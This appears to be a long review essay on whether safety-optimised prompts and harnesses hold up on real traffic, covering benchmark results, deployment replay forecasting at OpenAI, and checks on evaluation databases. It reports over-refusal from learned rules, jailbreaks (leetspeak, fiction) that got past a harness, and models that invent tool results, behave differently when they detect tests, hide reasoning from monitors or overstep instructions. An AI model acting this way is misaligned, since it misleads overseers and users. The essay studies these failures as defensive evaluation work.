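1. A language model sorts each proposed correction into a general rule, a patch for one case or a matter of style, and discards the last two. It also consults a list of rules accepted earlier, because a correction that keeps coming up is more likely to be general.
2. After each rewrite, TextReg compares the new prompt with the old one. If the prompt has grown by more than 20%, it asks for compression. If the instructions look narrower, it asks for broader ones.
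3. The next rewrite combines these requests with the corrections, and the corrections take priority if they conflict.

All the experiments used capability tasks. Fu and colleagues optimised prompts on logic puzzles with three objects and tested them on the same kinds of puzzle with five or seven. Each result below is the average accuracy, in per cent, over four small open models. TextReg calls the model that writes revisions about twice as often as TextGrad does, so Fu and colleagues also ran TextGrad with a number of calls similar to TextReg's.

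| New puzzles | TextGrad | TextGrad, equal budget | TextReg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical deduction, 5 objects | 49.8 | 54.9 | 56.9 |
| Logical deduction, 7 objects | 46.1 | 50.1 | 51.5 |
| Tracking swaps, 5 objects | 59.4 | 63.0 | 68.4 |
| Tracking swaps, 7 objects | 57.7 | 63.6 | 64.1 |

TextReg came first on all four, but most of its lead came from the extra calls. Its average advantage over TextGrad was 7.0 points with the normal budget and 2.3 points when both had the same budget.

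The growth of the prompts is better evidence for the diagnosis. Over 12 rounds, TextGrad's prompts grew from 41 tokens to an average of 351, while their accuracy on the seven-object puzzles fell from 42.0% to 39.8%. TextReg's prompts grew to 160 tokens and scored 47.0%. Length can't be the whole explanation, since a third optimiser, REVOLVE, produced shorter prompts of 131 tokens that scored only 43.9%.

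TextGrad did better than TextReg on fresh three-object puzzles. It raised accuracy from 91.0% to 92.2% on logical deduction and from 84.5% to 89.8% on tracking, while TextReg reached 91.5% and 86.0%. A developer who tested only on puzzles like these would therefore have picked TextGrad's prompts, even for the seven-object puzzles, where they did worse than the prompt they replaced. Some of that loss may come from the change of model, because the model used in optimisation answered the three-object puzzles and two other models answered the seven-object ones.

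A safety prompt could grow in the same way, with one new line for each attack among the learning cases. But adding objects to a puzzle is a much smaller change than moving from a benchmark to customers' messages, and a puzzle has one right answer, so we can't tell from these figures how much less effective a safety prompt would be on those messages.

### Safety systems on unseen tasks

The recent safety studies mostly optimise a harness, which is everything around the model that shapes its behaviour: the system prompt, filters, memory, and rules about which tools an agent may use. The headline gains attributed to the system prompt may therefore come from other parts of the harness.

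Qu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *SHE*, give the clearest account of what each part of the harness contributes. They took the first 200 of the 2,000 tasks in Agent-SafetyBench, a benchmark for agents that use tools, and used 15 to evolve their harness and 185 to test it. Each task ran once normally and under five kinds of attack, such as false entries in the agent's memory. In each of 20 rounds, GPT-5.5 diagnosed the failures, decided which part of the harness caused them and edited that part. The new version replaced the old one only if it was safer and at least as useful. Qu and colleagues then tested the final harness on AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful multi-step tasks that was not used in the search.

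| Defence | Successful attacks, Agent-SafetyBench | Harm score, AgentHarm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.6% | 51.9% |
| Fixed safety system prompt | 28.5% | 39.2% |
| Seed harness, before evolution | 8.6% | 19.8% |
| Evolved harness | 5.5% | 9.8% |

The evolved harness did transfer. Evolution cut the remaining attacks by about a third on Agent-SafetyBench and halved the harm score on AgentHarm. GPT-4o graded AgentHarm while GPT-5.5 graded the other benchmark, so the gain doesn't depend on pleasing the model that wrote the edits. The seed harness deserves most of the credit, though. It accounts for 32.1 of the 42.1 points by which the harm score fell, and it existed before the optimiser had seen a single failure. (The 39.2% for the fixed system prompt may be unreliable, because a rival defence called PROGENT has exactly the same results on all three AgentHarm measures, which suggests a copying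 error.)

To isolate each component's effect, Qu and colleagues restored the seed version of one component at a time in the evolved harness. Restoring the seed system prompt raised the success rate of attacks on Agent-SafetyBench from 5.5% to 7.0%, a difference of roughly 14 of the 925 attacked runs. The rate of unsafe behaviour on tasks without an attack stayed at 19.8%. Restoring the seed memory, tool policy or rules raised the attack success rate by 2.2, 1.8 and 0.9 points respectively. The four effects add up to 6.4 points, twice the total benefit of evolution, so the components evidently depend on one another and the prompt's share of the benefit can't be given as a single figure. This comparison used only Agent-SafetyBench, so it doesn't show how much the prompt contributed to the result on AgentHarm.

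In *SafeCoEvo*, Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a harness that keeps learning does better than a fixed one. Their agent worked through 1,024 episodes from two benchmarks, Agent-SafetyBench and Agent Security Bench, and updated its safety prompt, memory, skills and permissions after each one. As it worked, a separate model, called a guard, judged whether its actions were risky. They then froze both the agent and the guard and tested them on 300 new episodes, 200 of them from four new scenarios.

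On the new episodes, the share of unsafe outcomes was 74.67% with no defence, 24.33% with the guard alone and 7.67% with the evolved harness and the original guard. The evolved system also completed 80.00% of the tasks, compared with 23.00% for the guard alone and 25.67% for the harness and guard before any evolution, so it didn't become safer by doing less. On the 1,024 learning episodes, the unevolved version had 28.42% unsafe outcomes, slightly more than the guard alone. The benefit therefore came from what the harness learned, but its written parts evolved together, so the result can't be credited to the safety prompt alone. Retraining the guard on the first 512 episodes left the unsafe rate on the new episodes at 7.67%.

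In the same experiment, Cheng and colleagues' version of SHE had fewer unsafe outcomes than the guard alone on the learning episodes (24.06% against 28.13%), but more on the new episodes (29.19% against 24.33%). This would be expected if SHE's rules had fitted the learning episodes too closely. But Cheng and colleagues were testing a rival method, they had adapted it to update after every episode, and a difference of five points on 300 episodes could be due to chance.

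*SafeEvolve* (Mao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) adds less than its headline result suggests. It cut a small model's AgentHarm harm score from 56.45 to 12.27, but it also retrained the model's weights, so the drop isn't the effect of a prompt alone. Its rule for accepting an edit is still worth copying. It runs the old and new harness on the same tasks and accepts the new one only if it wins by a set margin without getting worse on safety, ordinary tasks or execution.

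Mukherjee and Tanjim searched over the program code around the model as well as the prompts, using 50 search cases and 50 separate test cases in each domain. Their system scored 0.781 on safety and TextGrad scored 0.747, a difference of about five cases out of 150 across three safety domains. The score fell to 0.716 when they removed a file of safety guidance written for each domain, so human instructions to the optimiser contributed about twice as much as the lead over TextGrad. They also ran the finished systems on 12 models, and theirs ranked first on eight. That ranking combines accuracy, safety and cost, so it can't show whether the safety gain carried over.

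### When a helpful clause becomes a permission

Khan, Kumar K. S. and colleagues (2026), in *Enmo Safety*, reported less favourable results, which are more informative for that reason. Their harness has a system prompt, keyword rules that add guidance to suspicious requests, an output filter, and "spotlighting", which puts tags around untrusted documents and tells the model to treat the contents as data. Spotlighting is meant to stop prompt injection, where someone hides instructions for the model in a document or web page.

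An optimiser proposed one change at a time, and a gate tested each change on 120 cases from six benchmarks (90 attacks and 30 harmless requests). A change passed if it did not increase unsafe responses, raised refusals of harmless requests by no more than 2 percentage points, and improved at least one of the two rates. Two of the 11 different proposals passed. One reduced refusals of harmless requests from ten to eight, and the other reduced unsafe responses from one to zero. The gate required no minimum improvement, so a difference of one case was enough to change the prompt.

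Both accepted changes were clauses meant to reduce over-refusal. The first barred the model from refusing requests on general legal grounds if they fell outside a list of serious harms. The second began "For benchmark tool-use tasks" and instructed the model to treat the listed tools and accounts as available in a sandbox. The optimiser was given only benchmark failures, and this second clause would be useless at best in a real product.

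On 150 new cases, Claude Haiku 4.5, the model used in the search, gave unsafe responses 1.8% of the time both with the evolved harness and with no harness. The harness stopped every prompt injection, but it also led the model to comply with a few harmful requests that it had refused without it, mostly for persuasive political misinformation. The search had left out two kinds of jailbreak. One of them, which wraps a request in fiction, succeeded 13.3% of the time with the harness and never without it.

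The same harness raised the unsafe rate of GPT-5.3-Codex from 8.0% to 13.3%. That model had never refused a harmless request in the test, so clauses against over-refusal could only make it less safe. Four cases went from unsafe to safe and ten went from safe to unsafe. This difference could be chance ($p = 0.18$), but the unsafe rate rose on every benchmark of harmful requests.

Khan and colleagues then revised the harness, required each change to pass on both models, and corrected a grader that had counted summarising a hidden instruction as obeying it. On 290 new cases, the revised version was at least as safe as no harness on both models, though none of the differences was statistically significant. They finally tried it on six models with another 300 cases. These are the shares of attacks that led to an unsafe response:

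| Model | No harness | Spotlighting only | Full harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.0% | 1.8% | 0.9% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.4% |
| MAI Code 1.1 Flash | 12.9% | 11.6% | 7.1% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 4.9% | 4.0% | 3.6% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 4.0% | 2.7% | 4.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 10.2% | 9.8% | 3.6% |

Spotlighting alone stopped every injection on all six models. The rest of the harness clearly added something only for MAI Code and Gemma, which started out least safe. Only their improvements over no harness were significant (p ≈ 0.035 for each), but these results came from 18 uncorrected tests, which should produce about one false positive by chance. For GLM, the full harness did worse than spotlighting alone and slightly worse than no harness.

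The keyword rules don't seem to explain the improvement, because within each version of the harness, attacks they flagged led to unsafe responses about as often as attacks they missed. Khan and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from the prompt and the spotlighting. This is some of the better evidence that safety text itself can help a weak model on cases that weren't used to select that text.

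The gain disappeared when the attacks were written in leetspeak, which replaces letters with similar-looking digits. Nearly all of them got past the revised harness's rules. Whenever the rules found nothing suspicious, the harness gave the model a message that no sign of harm had been detected and that it should complete the task. Claude Haiku 5.5 completed 16% of the harmful tool tasks with the harness and none without it, while MAI Code completed 28% with it and 12% without it. Each rate is based on 25 tasks, so both increases amount to four tasks. Rewording the message lowered the rates to 0% and 8%, but also made models refuse more harmless tool tasks.

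Leetspeak is an old trick that real attackers would try. The gate couldn't detect the problem because all its cases were in plain text. Although the prompt scored well on fresh cases, the clause that made two models more helpful to other users also made them easier to misuse.

### Does success on a second benchmark say much about users?

A new benchmark usually has different wording, tasks and scoring, so a gain that carries over to it can't come entirely from memorised phrases or a quirk of one grader. SHE's result on AgentHarm is useful evidence of this kind. If a prompt loses its gain on a second benchmark, the developer has good reason to expect trouble with users, whose messages differ in even more ways.

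But Agent-SafetyBench and AgentHarm both concentrate on dangerous situations. Good results on both are evidence about how the agent handles danger, which is a small part of traffic in most products. Suppose a new prompt cuts failures on harmful requests by 20 points on the first benchmark, 15 on the second, and 15 among real users. If harmful requests make up 1% of real traffic, the overall failure rate falls by 0.15 points. One extra needless refusal in about every 660 harmless conversations would cancel that gain if all failures count equally. Neither benchmark measures how many such refusals the prompt causes in ordinary conversations.

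The harmless requests in benchmarks are rarely ordinary either. In Enmo's first test, no version of the harness caused any refusals on XSTest, whose harmless questions sound dangerous. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 77.8% of harmless AgentHarm tasks without a harness and 72.2% with the evolved one. In many of those "refusals", the model explained that it couldn't run the tools, which existed only as text in the test.

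A benchmark's policy may also not suit the product, as with the question about buying rope. Qu and colleagues give the example of a user asking an agent to download the best note-taking app on their phone. Agent-SafetyBench counts it as unsafe for the agent to install the app, so SHE learned a rule that allows recommendations but blocks app-store downloads, installations and purchases. Qu and colleagues present this as a reusable safety boundary instead of a fix for the benchmark. For a phone assistant with permission to install apps, though, the rule blocks what the user asked for. It would count as a safety gain on any benchmark with the same policy, but as over-refusal in the product.

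SafeCoEvo guards against one form of this problem by removing benchmark names, task identifiers and exact examples from what the harness stores. That would have caught Enmo's clause about benchmark tasks, but not the app rule, which mentions no benchmark and reads like a sensible general precaution.

None of these experiments tested an optimised prompt on real users. Cheng and colleagues' "real-world deployment stream" consists of benchmark episodes in a fixed order, and the harness receives the benchmark's official verdict after each one. Real users seldom say whether a response was safe, and some who are harmed never report it. A controlled trial would randomly assign live conversations to the old or new prompt and have the same graders judge both groups. Until someone runs such a trial on a safety-optimised prompt, the evidence that its gain holds for real users remains indirect.

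## Can replayed real conversations predict behaviour after release?

A live trial exposes some users to a new prompt before anyone knows whether it is safer. A developer can estimate safety before release by sending messages from saved conversations to the new system and grading its replies. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They replaced the model, not the system prompt, so their results apply to prompts only by inference.

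### From old conversations to a forecast

Deployment simulation, as they call the method, goes like this:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, giving every eligible message the same chance.
2. Cut each conversation right after the chosen message. Everything that the user and the old model wrote up to that point stays, and the old model's next reply goes.
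3. Have the new model write that reply instead, in a set-up as close as possible to the real product.
4. Search the new replies for unfamiliar kinds of failure, then settle on a fixed grading instruction for each kind worth tracking.
5. Grade the replies. The share that fail is the forecast.
6. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, roughly 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. They tracked 20 categories of failure. Eleven cover harmful content, such as harassment or unsafe help with self-harm, and nine cover the model's conduct, such as inventing a tool's results. GPT-5 graded the final reply in each conversation, and for the conduct categories it also read the model's reasoning.

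The conversations came only from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers excluded temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and all traffic from employees, business accounts, the coding agent Codex, and the API, which outside developers use to run products with their own system prompts. They applied the same exclusions before and after release, so even a perfect forecast would not show that the method works on the excluded traffic.

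None of the 20 categories is over-refusal. The closest is asking for needless confirmation instead of doing the task, so a developer who copies the method needs to add a grader for unhelpful replies.

### Harvested prompts as predictors

OpenAI's regular safety tests include Challenging Prompts, a set taken from real conversations in which earlier models failed. Williams and colleagues compared these prompts with the replay on nine kinds of harmful content over three launches, 27 cases in all. In 13 cases, the real failure rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The replay correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these, and Challenging Prompts in seven. In the 14 cases with smaller changes, the replay was right eight times and Challenging Prompts nine, so neither did much better than chance.

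Three of the harvested prompts' six misses were in extremism. No model failed any of the extremism prompts, so that score could not change, though harder prompts might have fixed this. Without extremism, the count is nine out of ten against seven out of ten for the harvested prompts, a much less impressive lead.

The prediction errors on violent wrongdoing are more worrying because the prompts harvested from older models' failures predicted a change in the wrong direction. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, the failure rate on these prompts rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, while the real rate fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 replies. Replaying real conversations correctly predicted a fall.

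Harvested prompts are also a poor guide to how common a failure is. GPT-5.1 failed on 29.4% of the harvested harassment prompts but on only 0.07% of real replies. To forecast GPT-5.4's failure rates from such scores, Williams and colleagues fitted a line for each category, relating three earlier models' scores to their real failure rates. GPT-5.4 passed every harvested prompt for non-violent wrongdoing, and the line predicted 0.7 failures per 100,000 replies. The real figure was 11.4, and the replay had predicted 12.0.

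The replay had the better forecast in six of the nine categories. The p-value for the average difference was 0.047, but Williams and colleagues don't count this as confirmation, because they corrected errors in the comparison after seeing the results. They had also improved the replay after GPT-5.4 came out, though before looking at the model's real failure rates. With the forecasts they registered before the release, the p-value was 0.13.

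Scores on harvested prompts can also fall because of requests that the developer allows. GPT-5.5's score on the harvested hate prompts dropped from 0.943 to 0.868, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) attributes the drop to requests to translate hateful text, which OpenAI's policies permit. OpenAI still uses such prompts as a stress test, but its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the error rates don't represent average traffic.

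### The assumption that nothing changes

The simplest forecast is that every failure stays as common as it was with the previous model. Overall, the replay did not beat it. For GPT-5.4 the replay was closer in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse ($p = 0.66$ for the hypothesis that it was better). These are some of the forecasts, in failures per 100,000 replies:

| Failure | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, replay forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
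|---|---|---|---|
| Inventing or misstating tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The rate of false claims about tools (first row) tripled, and the replay forecast it almost exactly. The replay was much less accurate for calculator hacking (last row), in which the model does arithmetic with its browser tool and behaves as if it had searched the web. That rate also tripled, but the replay's forecast was 21 times too low and would have led a developer to expect the problem to nearly disappear.

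The average score depends heavily on a few common failures. Williams and colleagues scored each forecast by how improbable it made the real counts. For a rare failure with real rate $r$ and forecast $q$, the penalty per reply, compared with a perfect forecast, is about

$$r\ln\frac{r}{q} - r + q.$$

For the same proportional error, the penalty grows with $r$. The replay therefore received a larger penalty for forecasting fabricated facts 2.5 times too low than for forecasting calculator hacking 21 times too low. On average, the replay would have beaten the no-change forecast if fabricated facts had been left out, and would have lost by much more if the false claims about tools had been left out instead. A developer who cares most about rare, severe failures would want a different score.

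The replay beat the no-change forecast in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. This split slightly favours the replay, because a no-change forecast is by definition wrong by at least that factor in those 11 categories, and nobody knows in advance which categories they will be.

OpenAI's announcement of the method, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), reports that the median forecast across all three launches was off by a factor of 1.5. Forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is less impressive than it sounds, because some failures are hundreds of times as common as others, and any forecast that roughly separates common failures from rare ones will get a high correlation.

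The search for unfamiliar failures had one success. Searching the replayed conversations would have revealed calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1, before that model's release. Williams and colleagues call this limited evidence because they established it afterwards and for only one, fairly common failure. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure anything rarer than about one message in 200,000, and rarer harms need deliberate oversampling.

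### Where the errors came from

A forecast can go wrong because the replay doesn't reproduce the real product, or because users' conversations change after the release. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues waited until they had real GPT-5.4 conversations and replayed those with GPT-5.4 itself. Write $r(X \to Y)$ for the failure rate when model $X$ answers conversations recorded with model $Y$, and $r(X)$ for the real rate of $X$ after release. The forecast error for GPT-5.4 is then a product:

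$$\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4)} = \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}{r(5.4)} \times \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}.$$

The first factor on the right would be 1 if the replay environment were perfect, because the model and the source of the conversations are the same on both sides. The second factor isolates the effect of using conversations recorded with the older model.

Most of the large errors came from the environment. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold, so the environment must account for at least an eightfold error on calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was a difference between the software that generated the replayed replies and the software that serves ChatGPT. They have since fixed this difference.

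This is encouraging, because a developer can improve software but can't stop users from changing. Still, 2.5-fold is not small, and all these models came from one series within eight months. The researchers warn against assuming that the method would still work after a sudden jump in a model's abilities.

Tools are harder to reproduce. An agent may read files, search the web or delete data, and letting an unreleased model do this on live systems could cause the harm being studied. For about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, Williams and colleagues had a second model imitate the tools' responses. They gave it the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. A model asked to pick out the real session then chose the imitation 49.5% of the time, compared with 11.6% when the imitator didn't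 have this help. A rate of 50% would mean that it couldn't tell them apart. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the imitation was chosen 42% of the time in a later test with GPT-5.6 Sol.

That system card reduces the environment error in its forecasts by comparing two replays, instead of comparing one replay with a real rate. OpenAI replayed the same kind of GPT-5.5 conversations with both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so any flaw that affects both models equally cancels out of the ratio. The comparison predicted 40% more disallowed sexual content (from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies) and about 40% fewer bad responses on mental health. OpenAI used a lenient significance test and didn't correct for the number of categories, so one of these changes could be noise.

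It also measured how closely the replay reproduced GPT-5.5's real rates, and found a median error of 1.2-fold for harmful content and 1.5-fold for conduct. But the system card does not check the earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5, because the replay software had changed too much for a fair comparison. A developer that keeps improving its tools can therefore easily become unable to complete the last step of the method, which is comparing the forecast with what happened.

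### Can the model tell that it is being tested?

Another advantage of real conversations over written test cases is that they don't look like tests. Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.2's evaluation awareness in three ways. They asked a fresh copy of the model whether a full transcript came from a test or from real use. They also searched the reasoning behind each reply for statements that someone was testing the model's alignment, and for "metagaming", which is any reasoning about how others would grade or oversee the model's work.

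| | Real conversations | Replayed conversations | Alignment tests | Capability tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript classified as a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 99.99–100% | 98.89–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% | 0% |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 61.9–76.0% | 0.84–29.1% |

The first row shows whether a test is recognisable, not whether the model noticed it was a test while answering. Tests were often recognisable by their format, such as an exam-style question or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". In most of the real conversations that the model mistook for tests, users were trying out its abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

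Recognising a test matters if it changes what the model does. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) report in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that models' awareness of being tested has already affected alignment test results. In OpenAI's data, a monitor rated the influence of metagaming on the model's decisions at 50 to 73 out of 100 in the alignment tests, and below 0.1 in both real and replayed conversations.

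It is less clear how far this applies to the databases developers use to select safety prompts. The tests in the comparison covered scheming, cheating on tasks, coding and mathematics, and none was a collection of harmful requests like HarmBench. OpenAI also points out that many of its safety tests come from real traffic and don't have this problem. But prompts from real traffic can look entirely natural to the model and still be a poor sample of what users send.

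An optimised prompt could itself reveal to the model that it is being tested. The clause about benchmark tasks that Khan and colleagues' optimiser added is a very clear hint. If the model is more careful when it suspects a test, such a hint may improve the prompt's score. An easy check would be to run the test-or-real classification under both the old and the new prompt. The measures based on reasoning may become less useful with newer models, since OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning.

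### Public conversations as a substitute

Many developers have no user conversations to replay yet, and outside auditors can't see the ones developers do have. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the replay with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, the public collection that Dong and colleagues also used. Volunteers shared its million conversations between April 2023 and May 2024 in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

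The average forecast from WildChat was off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT conversations. WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would fail less often in a given category 63.9% of the time. That is clearly better than chance, but a developer using them to choose between two systems would still be wrong more than a third of the time.

In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested the same idea on five OpenAI models, and 95% of their forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. Replaying WildChat conversations also produced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about the real rate, even though no model behaved that way when users wrote those messages. When the grader couldn't see the models' reasoning, as an outsider couldn't, the average error on conduct rose from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold.

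The forecasts were worst for failures involving tools and long tasks, which rarely occur in WildChat. Sheahan and Carroll report errors there about 37 times as large as in other categories. That figure is hard to reconcile with an average of 3.6 across all the conduct categories, most of which belong to that group, so the finding that these errors were larger is more reliable than the figure itself. About two thirds of the conversations in their sample had at most two user messages, and 3% were just a single greeting.

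Sheahan and Carroll also found evidence that favours synthetic tests. They ranked models from several companies by how often GPT-5.4 flagged a problem in their replies to WildChat messages. Eleven of these models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates high-stakes conversations, and the two rankings put 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order. Sheahan and Carroll aren't sure why. Both rankings may reflect a general quality that good models share, such as following instructions and admitting uncertainty. Two system prompts for the same model would differ much less in this quality, so the rankings seem unlikely to agree as closely for prompts.

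WildChat would be a poor substitute for a specialised product's own conversations. If a bank tested its chatbot on WildChat, the right answer to most messages would be that the chatbot only deals with banking. A prompt that turned nearly everyone away would score very well, but the bank would learn nothing about how the chatbot responds to customers who can't pay their mortgage.

### Swapping the prompt instead of the model

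The same replay could hold the model fixed and change only the system prompt. The developer would take conversations recorded under the starting prompt $p_0$, cut each at a user message, and generate two new replies, one under $p_0$ and one under the optimised prompt $p^\star$. Let $F(h, p)$ be 1 if the reply to the cut conversation $h$ under prompt $p$ is a failure, and 0 otherwise. With $n$ conversations, the estimated safety gain is

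$$\hat G_{\text{replay}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[F(h_i, p_0) - F(h_i, p^\star)\bigr].$$

OpenAI hasn't published a test of this, but its comparison of GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.6 Sol has the same structure. A prompt change should in some ways be the easier case, because the model, tools and serving software stay the same and users may not notice the change.

Generating a new reply under the old prompt, even though the log already contains one, removes part of the environment error. Suppose the replay reproduces only half of the real failures under either prompt. In the earlier invented example, where the real failure rate fell from 1% to 0.7%, the replayed rate would fall from 0.5% to 0.35%. The drop in percentage points would be half the true one, but the proportional reduction of 30% would be correct. Comparing the new prompt's replayed 0.35% with the 1% in the logs would overstate the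 reduction as 65%.

The developer also has to reproduce the rest of the model's input, such as the date, stored facts about the user and the list of tools. Small differences in instructions can change a model's behaviour. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol can be more prone to overstep its instructions in coding work when the system prompt stresses persistence.

The biggest weakness of replay is that the earlier replies in each conversation come from the old prompt. For example, a companion chatbot's old prompt might allow flirting and its new one forbid it. After 30 flirtatious replies, the model may continue in the same tone whatever its instructions are, although the conversation would never have got that far under the new prompt. Replay would then understate the gain. It can also overstate the gain if the model refused a first request under the old prompt and the user left, because the log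 has no later messages on which a more permissive prompt might have failed.

Running both prompts on the same conversations doesn't cancel this error, because only the old prompt is tested on conversations it helped produce. In OpenAI's tests, using conversations from the previous model changed the GPT-5.4 rates by a factor of up to about 2.5. A prompt change with even a fraction of that effect could hide a 30% reduction in failures or create a false one. Calculating the gain separately for first messages, which have no earlier replies, provides a partial check. If the gain is much larger there than later in conversations, the old replies are probably making the new prompt perform worse, though the later messages may also be harder.

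Users will also react to the new replies, and a replay that stops after one reply can't show how. Someone whose harmless question is refused may reword it, give up or go to another product. Someone with a harmful request may reword it and succeed on the third attempt. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement when they simulated more than one turn, but that was a preliminary result for new models. A safety prompt that causes more refusals directly changes what many users write next. A one-reply replay would also miss most of the benefit of a prompt that prevents the slow mutual reinforcement Moore and colleagues found in chat logs.

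If an optimiser uses the replayed conversations to choose among prompts, the developer needs to set some aside for the final comparison, preferably recent ones. Williams and colleagues found that a typical failure rate varied more from week to week under a single model than from one model to the next. They couldn't tell how much of the weekly variation came from users, because OpenAI was also updating the system prompt and other settings during those weeks.

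Such updates would allow a direct test of the prompt swap. A developer who has changed a system prompt and kept conversations from before and after the change could replay the earlier conversations under the new prompt, then compare the predicted failure rate with the rate users actually encountered after the change. Replaying the later conversations under the new prompt would also show, as it did for GPT-5.4, how much of the prediction error came from the replay environment and how much from differences between the earlier and later conversations.

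## How can a database be checked against real traffic?

A developer with saved conversations can also use them to check the evaluation database. Kaur lists "distributional validity" among three conditions that any safety evaluation has to meet, meaning that the test inputs must represent those the system receives in use. The easiest checks compare only the messages, so they need no new replies from the model, and they show which kinds of message the database lacks. The last check compares how several prompts rank on the database and on real messages. It takes more work, but it bears directly on the choice of prompt.

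### Comparing shares

A developer can start by having a person or language model label every item in the database and in a random sample of the logs by subject, apparent intent, language and length band. Ideally, the developer hides which set each item came from. The result is two percentages for each category, its share of the database and its share of the sampled logs.

The Jensen-Shannon distance reduces the comparison of shares to one number per attribute. It measures how far each set's shares are from the average of the two sets. With base-2 logarithms, it runs from 0 for identical shares to 1 for sets with no category in common. The distance between the earlier invented database, which is mostly harmful requests, and its mostly ordinary traffic is 0.86.

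Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues (2026), in *From Production Traffic to Post-Training*, used this distance to build a benchmark from about 100,000 monthly queries at T-Tech, a Russian company. They wanted varied prompts that still resembled the traffic, much of which came from a few templates. The benchmark measures general quality, not safety. In these results, a higher diversity score means more varied prompts, and the other columns give the distance from production traffic:

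| Sampling method | Diversity | Model requested | Prompt length | Service | Task type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.653 | 0.001 | 0.083 | 0.001 | 0.000 |
| Most different prompts first | 0.944 | 0.403 | 0.295 | 0.683 | 0.019 |
| Template-aware | 0.953 | 0.122 | 0.098 | 0.281 | 0.015 |

The template-aware method groups near-identical prompts and gives each group places in proportion to the square root of its size. A template with 10,000 requests gets ten times as many places as one with 100, instead of 100 times as many. This sacrifices some representativeness, since the distance on services rose from 0.001 to 0.281, although Tsymboi and colleagues write that the method improves coverage without such a loss. Even the random sample had a distance of 0.083 on prompt length, so a small distance doesn't prove that a database is unrepresentative.

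Measuring a rare category requires a very accurate labeller. If 1% of real messages are harmful, and the labeller catches 90% of them but also flags 1% of the harmless ones, the measured share will be 1.9%, nearly double the true figure. Tsymboi and colleagues' task classifier matched the human consensus in 90.6% to 99.6% of cases, which is accurate enough to sort common tasks but not to measure a category that makes up 1% of traffic.

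A database can also match real traffic on the share of messages with each attribute but lack messages that combine two attributes. For example, it may have plenty of messages in Spanish and plenty about self-harm, but none in Spanish about self-harm. Comparing a single score per message is an even weaker check, because two sets could have the same spread of scores without having any subjects in common. Dong and colleagues found that GPT-4.1's quality ratings had a similar spread for their own queries and for WildChat's, and took this as a sign that their queries capture the characteristics of real ones.

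### Usage summaries that protect privacy

Users put sensitive information in their conversations, so a company may not want its staff to read them. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system, also called Clio, that gives Anthropic a breakdown of its traffic without staff reading the conversations. A language model summarises each conversation and leaves out private details. Clio groups similar summaries, and a model writes a title and description for each group. Clio then discards groups with too few accounts or conversations, and a model removes any group whose description still contains private information. Analysts see the remaining groups and their sizes. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about 49 dollars.

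Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 model-written conversations with known topics, and it put 94% of them in the right category. Real conversations are probably harder to sort, because nobody wrote them to fit a topic.

Harmless requests that look suspicious may be the most useful thing to find when checking a safety database against real traffic. Clio showed that Anthropic's safety classifiers were wrongly flagging people who wanted help with their CVs and Dungeons & Dragons players who were discussing how much damage their characters could do. Someone inventing test cases for over-refusal would be unlikely to think of either.

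The privacy rules also hide rare but serious misuse from safety teams, because they discard small groups. Tamkin and colleagues accept that Clio is not useful for finding a single extreme case. For its own safety investigations, Anthropic drops the minimum group size and lets only a few authorised staff see the results. The privacy protection isn't perfect either, since *CLIOPATRA* (2026) is about extracting private information from such summaries.

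### Training a classifier to tell the sets apart

Comparing shares only finds differences that someone thought to label. A classifier can find others. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, set out the procedure:

1. Take equal numbers of database cases and real messages, and mark each with its source.
2. Shuffle them and split them into a training part and a held-out part.
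3. Train a classifier on the training part to predict the source of each message.
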